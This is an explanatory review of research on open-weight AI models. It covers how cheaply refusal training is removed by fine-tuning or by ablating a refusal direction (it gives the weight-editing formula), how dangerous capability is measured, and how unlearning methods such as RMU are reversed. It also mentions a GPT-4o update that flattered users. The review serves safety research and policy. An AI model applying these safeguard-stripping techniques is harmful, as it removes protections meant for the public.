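# From refusal training to capability removal in open-weight AI models

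## Why does refusal training come off so easily?

An open-weight AI model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers often train such models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer, before publishing them. But anyone with the parameters can undo this training quickly and for little money. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep a model from having the dangerous knowledge, either by never teaching it or by erasing it later, which are together called capability removal. The case for capability removal starts from the fact that a model acquires its knowledge and its refusals at different stages of training.

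### Knowing and refusing

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Its parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine what the function does. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a vast quantity of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens a little more probable. Some knowledge of chemistry makes text about chemistry easier to predict, so these adjustments build that knowledge into the weights without anyone entering facts by hand.

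Pretraining produces a model that continues text. To make it answer questions, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, selected set of examples. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model of 13 billion parameters pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and case law. To make it conversational, its developers then fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and after that on exercises graded by a modern model. Its score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Fine-tuning taught it to respond like an assistant, but most of what it could talk about came from pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models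 in general acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards.

Refusal training happens in the later stage. The developer gives the model examples of dangerous requests followed by refusals, or rewards it for declining, until it is likely to refuse such requests. This can work without much change to the weights that encode the dangerous subject. *The Open-Weight Problem* (Kim, 2026), an explainer for people in policy, calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic". It changes when a model answers but leaves what the model knows largely intact.

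There is direct evidence that refusal and knowledge are separate inside the models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a pattern of internal activity that governed refusal and that they could strengthen or suppress. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B normally lists things like flexibility and less back pain. With the refusal pattern strengthened, it declined because yoga can be dangerous, although it had not lost any facts about yoga. Refusal probably involves more than a single pattern, as the title of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, but a more complicated mechanism would still be different from missing knowledge.

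### What a developer gives up by publishing the weights

Most people use AI models through a website, an app or their own software, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For these hosted models, refusal training is one safeguard among several. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers layering protections across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that others remain if one fails. Even hosted models need these layers, because in the tests the report summarises, skilled attackers given ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time.

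Publishing a model's weights removes nearly all of these layers. Hosted services commonly run filters, which are separate programs that read the user's request or the model's answer and block harmful ones. A developer can supply filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that the user can trivially disable them. The developer also can't monitor how the model is used, since a model on a private machine sends no record of its use to anyone. Nor can the developer ban users or check their identities, because they don't need an account to run the model.

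The developer also loses the ability to withdraw a flawed model. In April 2025 OpenAI restored the earlier version of its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month by Casper and colleagues' count, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

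The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes, however, that many people reach open-weight models through a company that runs them in the cloud, sometimes the developer itself. Such a company could in principle filter and monitor use. But someone with bad intentions doesn't have to use it, so the only safeguard that reliably comes with the downloaded file is whatever training has put into the weights. How much this matters depends on how capable the downloadable models are. The *International AI Safety Report* put their lag behind the leading closed models at under a year, and Kim puts it at roughly three months.

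### What it costs to remove refusals

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity to undo a safeguard, most often by further training. Early results on the cost of tampering came from models far weaker than today's, but they shaped the debate.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., October 2023) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could pay to fine-tune. Each model was given 330 harmful requests across 11 categories of prohibited use, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the share of answers with the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of under 20 cents. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred.

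The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, and ten examples cannot teach a model 11 categories of harmful content. The models' harmful answers must have come mainly from what they had already learned, which is why Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". They also found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals unintentionally. One pass over a popular set of ordinary instructions raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 16.1%.

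Refusal training can be removed with little effect on a model's general ability. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tested this on the largest Llama 2, which was the most capable open-weight model when it was released. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they cut its refusal rate on 783 harmful questions from 95% to 0.6%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, was 0.62 before and 0.63 after. By July 2024, according to *Badllama 3*, the cost had fallen to under 50 cents for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's next model, Llama 3, and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The paper estimates that the work took hundreds of processor-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

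The broadest test of whether developers have since fixed this is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI. It subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, trying many settings for each pairing, and scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. It counted only results where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam. This cap matters because a model that agrees to everything but gets most things wrong is not much use to an attacker. Without it, one model reached its most "harmful" state while its exam score fell from 59% to 18%.

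For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering pushed the harmfulness score above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ended between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 were versions of a single Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened against tampering, but the hardening mostly made no difference. The best of the five lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but even before any attack its exam score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack after the team tuned them for it, but none withstood the full-strength attacks.

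The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports on 21 of the most popular models, but they cover a narrow range. All are variants of three families (Llama, Qwen and Mistral), none has more than 8 billion parameters, and some are plain pretrained models that never had much refusal training to lose. The scoring also rewards a convincing answer even if it is wrong, so the results establish that the models will answer but are weak evidence of how dangerous the answers are.

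Still, nothing suggests that size protects a model. In preliminary runs by Hossain and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports an analysis by the AI company Anthropic in which removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, a current and much more capable model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, cost about $1,200. That is well above the 2024 prices, but a private person could still afford it.

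Removing refusals used to take expertise as well as money, but it has recently become far more accessible, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Many users can skip the work by downloading an uncensored model, a copy whose refusals someone else has removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 of these on the sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

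These findings show that refusal training on a published model stops only people who make no effort to remove it. Casper and colleagues go further and argue that enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard. If they are right, it makes sense to measure safeguards by their tamper resistance, meaning how much data, computation and skill it takes to undo them. The findings don't settle whether developers should publish weights. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the TamperBench researchers, calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the University of Waterloo announcement.

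### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

A model can fail to give a dangerous answer because it withholds what it knows or because it lacks the knowledge. The two cases may look the same to a casual user, but an attacker has to do very different things in each.

Political censorship offers a harmless example of suppression. Chinese developers train their open-weight models to avoid certain subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 90 questions on such subjects. One asks which symbols people in China use to remember the events of June 4, 1989, at Tiananmen Square. True answers include candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man. The models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods on questions like this, but they occasionally answer correctly, which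 a model that had never read about the protests could not do. When the researchers asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were false, they did so nearly as well as an uncensored model. The results show that the facts are still in the weights, but they don't measure how thorough the censorship is, because the researchers picked questions that tended to draw a mixture of true and false answers.

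For absence, the cleanest examples are again models that learned only from old text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretrained TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Then they gave it short descriptions of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable the model found each one:

surprise in bits per byte = −(sum of ln *p* over the tokens) ÷ (ln 2 × length of the text in bytes)

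Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A token with a probability of one half adds one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten. TypewriterLM's surprise rises for events after its cutoff, while that of Llama 3.1, a modern model of similar size, stays comparatively flat across the centuries. Someone who wanted TypewriterLM to discuss the Second World War would have to teach it about the war, because there is no refusal to remove.

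The forget domain is the subject on which a model's performance should fall, and the retain domain is everything else, where performance should hold up. For TypewriterLM, the forget domain is the world after 1913. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that a modern model told to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers.

Leaving material out of training hurts performance in the retain domain, though it is hard to tell from the old-text models by how much. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model of the same design that they trained on modern web text with the same amount of computation. The two performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on knowledge. Excluding questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the team suspects that badly scanned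 pages and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. A developer who left out, say, methods of making a pathogen more dangerous would remove a far smaller share of human knowledge than everything since 1930.

Filtering training data also never removes knowledge completely. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but some later writing slipped through, and talkie still names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and has some knowledge of the division of Germany. It can also use information in the prompt. Given a few sample programs in Python, a programming language created decades after the latest text meant for its training, talkie sometimes wrote a correct new program, though never more than a single simple line or a small change to one of the samples.

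## How is a model's raw capability measured?

Developers who publish a model's weights have usually reported how often it refuses unsafe requests. This refusal rate is informative for a hosted model, because every customer gets the version that refuses. But a determined attacker who has the weights will use a copy altered to stop refusing, which the reported rate doesn't describe. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss models, makes this its main objection to earlier safety tests.

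Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. One test in the study requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20% on it. The released gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it declined to answer. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and gave it further training in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

Evaluators who want to know what an attacker could get from a model remove its refusals before testing it. Deciding what to test is harder. A multiple-choice quiz measures what the model knows, a simulated task measures what it can do on its own, and a trial with human volunteers measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Uplift is closest to what matters, but trials are slow and expensive, so most published numbers come from quizzes and simulated tasks.

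### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a project of FAR.AI, define the safety gap as a model's dangerous capability with its safeguards stripped minus its dangerous capability as released. Ideally they would measure capability with realistic dangerous questions and expert answers, but they know of no such benchmark, and publishing one would itself be a risk. They estimate it from two numbers that are easier to get:

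effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = effective dangerous capability when stripped − effective dangerous capability as released

Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge a weapon-maker would need. The toolkit checks which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse. Compliance is the share of openly harmful questions, 283 of them on biological weapons, that the model answers when it can write freely.

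Suppose a model answers 85% of the quiz correctly and complies with 4% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.85 × 0.04, or 0.034. If stripping raises compliance to 90% without changing accuracy, effective dangerous capability rises to 0.765, and the safety gap is about 0.73.

Dombrowski and colleagues stripped the models in two ways. They fine-tuned them on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers, and they separately deleted the refusal pattern that Arditi and colleagues had found. The deletion needs no training, only a change to each weight matrix *W* that feeds the model's running internal activity:

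*W*′ = *W* − (*r* *r*ᵀ ÷ |*r*|²) *W*

Here *r* is the refusal pattern written as a column of numbers. The subtraction removes the part of *W* that produces this pattern, so the altered model can no longer form it.

The main results cover five Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology quiz rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and stripping hardly changed it. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology questions, while stripped versions complied with up to 95%. As released, most of the models scored below 0.05 for effective dangerous capability, whatever their size. The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception because it complied much more often than the others before stripping. Once stripped, the larger models scored higher, so the safety gap widened with size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

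A developer who tested only the released versions would thus have seen almost no change while the underlying capability rose. The toolkit probably also understates the rise, because random guessing on a four-option quiz gets 25%. After a standard correction for guessing, the smallest model scored about 40% and the largest about 80%.

Stripping refusals by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less in the larger models. Deleting the refusal pattern left quality about the same. The team's hardware couldn't run that method on the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, so the result for that model comes from fine-tuning alone.

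The multiplication is a rough shortcut because it assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that the estimate is too high if that is false. A small safety gap also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe. A model that never refuses has a gap of zero however dangerous it is, because it has no refusals to strip. An attacker cares about the stripped score rather than the gap, and capability removal is meant to lower that score.

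### OpenAI's worst-case study

The toolkit only removes safeguards, but a capable attacker might also try to make a model better at something dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how far such an attacker could get, using a method Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

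The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours those that earn a reward. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought the refusal rate close to zero without hurting general ability. For biology, the team then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. One set consisted of laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model had inserted for gpt-oss to find. For computer security, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles that players solve by breaking into deliberately flawed programs.

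OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with its hosted model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and lost on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though it had been trained on that task.

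The extra training made almost no difference in computer security. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no model, including o3, got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking.

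OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results in deciding whether to release the models. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach what its internal safety framework calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests.

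That last argument is about marginal risk, the risk a released model adds beyond what other models, search engines and books already allow. OpenAI may have overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because it did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models and so underestimated their worst case. But it may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because it used small training sets and basic tools, and did not try restoring the hazardous documents it had filtered out of pretraining. The margin was also not large in absolute terms, since OpenAI was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues point out a deeper problem with marginal risk, which is that if each release only has to be about as dangerous as the one before, a series of small increases can add up to a high level of danger.

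### Cyber tests in 2026

The finding that open-weight models were poor hackers went out of date within a year. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI matches each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well, then counts the months between their releases.

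AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded non-expert could solve to ones that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one, The Last Ones, uses an imitation corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. The overall estimate of the lag is 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rates the model's cyber ability as similar to that of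 Opus 4.6.

The lag can't be used to predict how big the next jump will be. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat them.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due to be released. On average, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a multi-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

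The institutes also tested whether Kimi K3 could write exploits, programs that turn a software flaw into an attack. The benchmark contains 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. The evaluators had switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

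Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 followed in August, after its weights were held back for two weeks of safety testing. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. It succeeded in 50 of 410 exploit attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. An open-weight model had come close to one of the April advances in about four months.

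Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in the comparison, but others also rate GLM-5.3 highly. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, cited by Fasano and colleagues, ranks it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Zhipu's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put the model level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%).

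### What the scores miss

Some of these numbers are probably too low because evaluators rarely do as much elicitation as a motivated attacker could. Elicitation means using better prompts, tools or further training to get a model's best performance. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

GLM-5.3 suggests that a test can greatly underestimate a model's raw capability. Zhipu built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to more training after pretraining. Japan's AI Safety Institute nonetheless rated its ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Few attackers could afford a developer's training run, but even a careful test of GLM-5.2 in June would have missed what further training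 could get out of the same base model by August.

Price also matters, because an attacker with a cheap model can try again after a failure. AISI put the cost of one long run on its simulated networks at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. One success in ten is enough for some purposes, such as searching published code for flaws, where failures go unnoticed. But Wallace and colleagues note that repeated failures on a live network risk detection. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges.

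Other features of the tests raise the scores. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, it doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and its designers built in a route to the goal. UK AISI / CAISI therefore read Kimi K3's one full success as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in. It did worse on real targets. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes it as the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage scenarios, but it had no confirmed successes in open-ended research on real systems.

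A model's memory can also inflate its score. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which can reveal the planted change by comparison. Sometimes this gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. Such a comparison wouldn't help an attacker find a flaw that was always in the code. Irregular has also seen closed models draw on memory this way, so it doesn't necessarily distort the comparison between open and closed models.

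It is also unclear which ability the cyber tests measure. When a model stalls partway through a network, AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long task. Irregular thinks the remaining gap between open and closed models has less to do with security knowledge than with reliability over long operations, which fits the failures OpenAI saw in gpt-oss. If that is right, capability removal can do less in cybersecurity than in biology. A developer can leave documents about pathogens out of the training data, but removing a model's ability to plan and persist would also make it less useful for ordinary work.

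### From scores to uplift

In biology, the main weakness of these tests is that answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. WMDP tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and most of OpenAI's tests used harmless proxies for steps where people tend to get stuck. OpenAI tried to get closer to laboratory work with questions about 52 protocols that scientists with doctorates had used themselves and that can't be found online. The model has to identify what went wrong when someone carries out a step badly. But its answer is still text, and a novice who reads it still has to do the work by hand.

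Only an experiment with people can measure that step. Hong and colleagues ran one in the summer of 2025 and published it as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic material. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a handful of people in each.

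The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though even that could have been chance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial counts against the idea that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists, but AI help could still have slightly reduced success on a single task or doubled it. The trial can't show what the stronger models released since then would do.

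## Can a trained model be made to forget for good?

A developer who finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model could train a new one on different text, but would have to pay for pretraining again. A cheaper alternative is unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge from the existing model, so that an attacker who strips the refusals still can't get it. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, a web page introducing one such method, describes unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether". Later experiments found that this method and others like it mostly hide the knowledge, and that a little further training brings it back.

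### How unlearning works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method together with WMDP, the multiple-choice quiz that the safety gap study used to measure dangerous knowledge. The team spent more than $200,000 developing the quiz, partly to give researchers a shared way to test unlearning. The questions cover precursors and components of dangerous information, and the question writers removed 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. A model scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public quiz as a stand-in for the more sensitive questions.

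Li and colleagues call their method representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called the token's representation, and passes the list to the next layer. RMU scrambles the representations of hazardous text at one layer and leaves those of other text alone.

The developer needs a sample of text from the forget domain and a sample of harmless text. For biology, Li and colleagues used research papers related to the quiz questions, but not the questions themselves, and took the harmless text from Wikipedia. Training then lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired result. Here it has two parts:

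forget loss = average over hazardous tokens *t* of |*M*′(*t*) − *c* *u*|²

retain loss = average over harmless tokens *t* of |*M*′(*t*) − *M*(*t*)|²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

*M*(*t*) is the representation of token *t* in the original model, and *M*′(*t*) is its representation in the model being changed. *u* is a list of random numbers, scaled so that their squares sum to one, which the developer draws once and keeps fixed. The number *c* sets how large the scrambled representations should be, and α sets the weight given to preserving everything else. The bars and the square mean the sum of the squared differences between two lists.

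Each training step slightly adjusts the weights to lower the total loss. The forget loss falls as every hazardous token's representation moves towards the same large, meaningless list of numbers, *c* *u*. Later layers process this list poorly, so the model loses information about the text's subject. The retain loss rises when representations of harmless text move away from those in the original model, which helps limit wider damage. Li and colleagues found that they needed to adjust only three neighbouring layers.

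On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, RMU cut accuracy on the biology quiz from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the computer security quiz fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. On the larger Yi-34B, biology accuracy fell from 75.3% to 30.7%. Scores on MMLU, a general exam, fell by only one or two points on each of the three models tested. Three earlier unlearning methods either left much of the biology knowledge in place or badly damaged the model.

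The average loss on MMLU is small, but the loss is larger in subjects close to the forget domain. The model largely kept its score on college biology, while its scores on virology and computer security dropped sharply. Li and colleagues warn that erasing security knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest that a developer could serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

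Tests by RMU's developers gave some reason to think that the knowledge was gone. A simple classifier trained to read the right answers from the unlearned model's representations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that would extract a hazardous answer succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Still, the developers acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. They had hosted models in mind, and said their work did not address people who retrain a downloaded model.

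### Gone or only hidden?

Retraining an unlearned model on virology and then testing it on virology doesn't show whether unlearning had removed the knowledge, because a model that does well may have either recovered what it knew or learned the subject again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that distinguishes these two cases.

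They start with a definition of removal. Suppose that a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, the weights after unlearning should give no clue to which year is right. In symbols:

*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

Here *Y* is the true answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, and *U*(θ) is the weights afterwards. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

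Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment. They take facts that contain almost no information about one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century, and apply unlearning to all of them. They then reteach the model 628 of the facts and test it on another 157. The model could hardly have inferred those from the retaught facts, so if it gets them right, the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

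Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, including RMU, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Besides the event years, they used subjects from MMLU and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They measured the result as follows:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Among versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy in the retain domain, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88%. This rate isn't corrected for guessing, but it is far above what chance would produce. If the original model gets 70% right, random answers would get 25% right, for a recovery rate of 36%. Retraining brought back most of the event years even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy in the retain domain to 25%.

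The results were different for facts the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people's birthdays and then tried to make it forget them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, so the models did little better than one that had never seen the birthdays, which scored at most 31%. Unlearning may therefore work on knowledge added late in training, and researchers who test a method on facts they have just put into a model are likely to overestimate how well it removes knowledge from pretraining.

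A low recovery rate on this test wouldn't prove that the facts were gone, because a method could hide each fact in a different way, so that recovering some wouldn't expose the rest. The test also can't measure the removal of a skill such as programming, which is hard to divide into independent facts.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested how little retraining an attacker needs to undo unlearning. They found that RMU had lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, in the version Li and colleagues had published, from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on ten examples of harmless text from outside the forget domain raised the score to 61.6%, while the MMLU score fell by less than two points. Ten such examples can't teach a model expert virology, so RMU must have left most of the knowledge in place.

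For comparison, Łucki and colleagues trained another copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on the same subjects. After the same ten examples, its score returned to 57.0%, so RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training. A third copy, trained with an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation (NPO), returned to 52.7%. With 1,000 harmless examples, all three copies recovered fully.

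They could also undo RMU without retraining. They brought the score to 64.7% by suppressing certain patterns of internal activity, much as Arditi and colleagues had done to switch off refusal. A prompt search adapted to RMU reached 53.9%, which suggests that the search by Li and colleagues had failed because it was poorly suited to RMU. However, a restored quiz score doesn't always mean the model is useful. With the adapted prompts, the model could again hold a conversation about the quiz questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

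### Training against tampering

Later methods tried to disrupt dangerous knowledge more thoroughly or to prepare the model for an attack. Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the first approach. Like RMU, it changes the model's representations of harmful content. But while RMU pushes them towards one random list of numbers, circuit breaking trains the model until they are at right angles to the original ones, so they share nothing with the directions that used to encode the unwanted concept. When the model begins to produce harmful text, its output then becomes incoherent. The procedure doesn't account for an attacker who trains the model again.

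*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that builds the attack into the training. TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as circuit breaking, and then runs one training process inside another.

The inner loop simulates an attacker. It takes the current model, picks one of several kinds of tampering, and fine-tunes the model for several steps to restore the dangerous knowledge. The outer loop then measures how well the attack worked and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that it will work less well next time. The whole cycle repeats hundreds of times. The developer is looking for the weights θ that give the lowest value of:

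λ₁ × average over attacks of tamper loss(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × retain loss(θ)

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack. The tamper loss is low if the attacked model still can't produce the dangerous material. The retain loss is low if the unattacked model predicts ordinary text well and represents it much as it did before TAR. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two losses.

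The difficult part is working out how to adjust the original weights, because the tamper loss depends on them only through a series of attack steps. As a shortcut, Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. They work out which adjustment would make the attacked model worse at the dangerous task, then apply that adjustment to the original weights.

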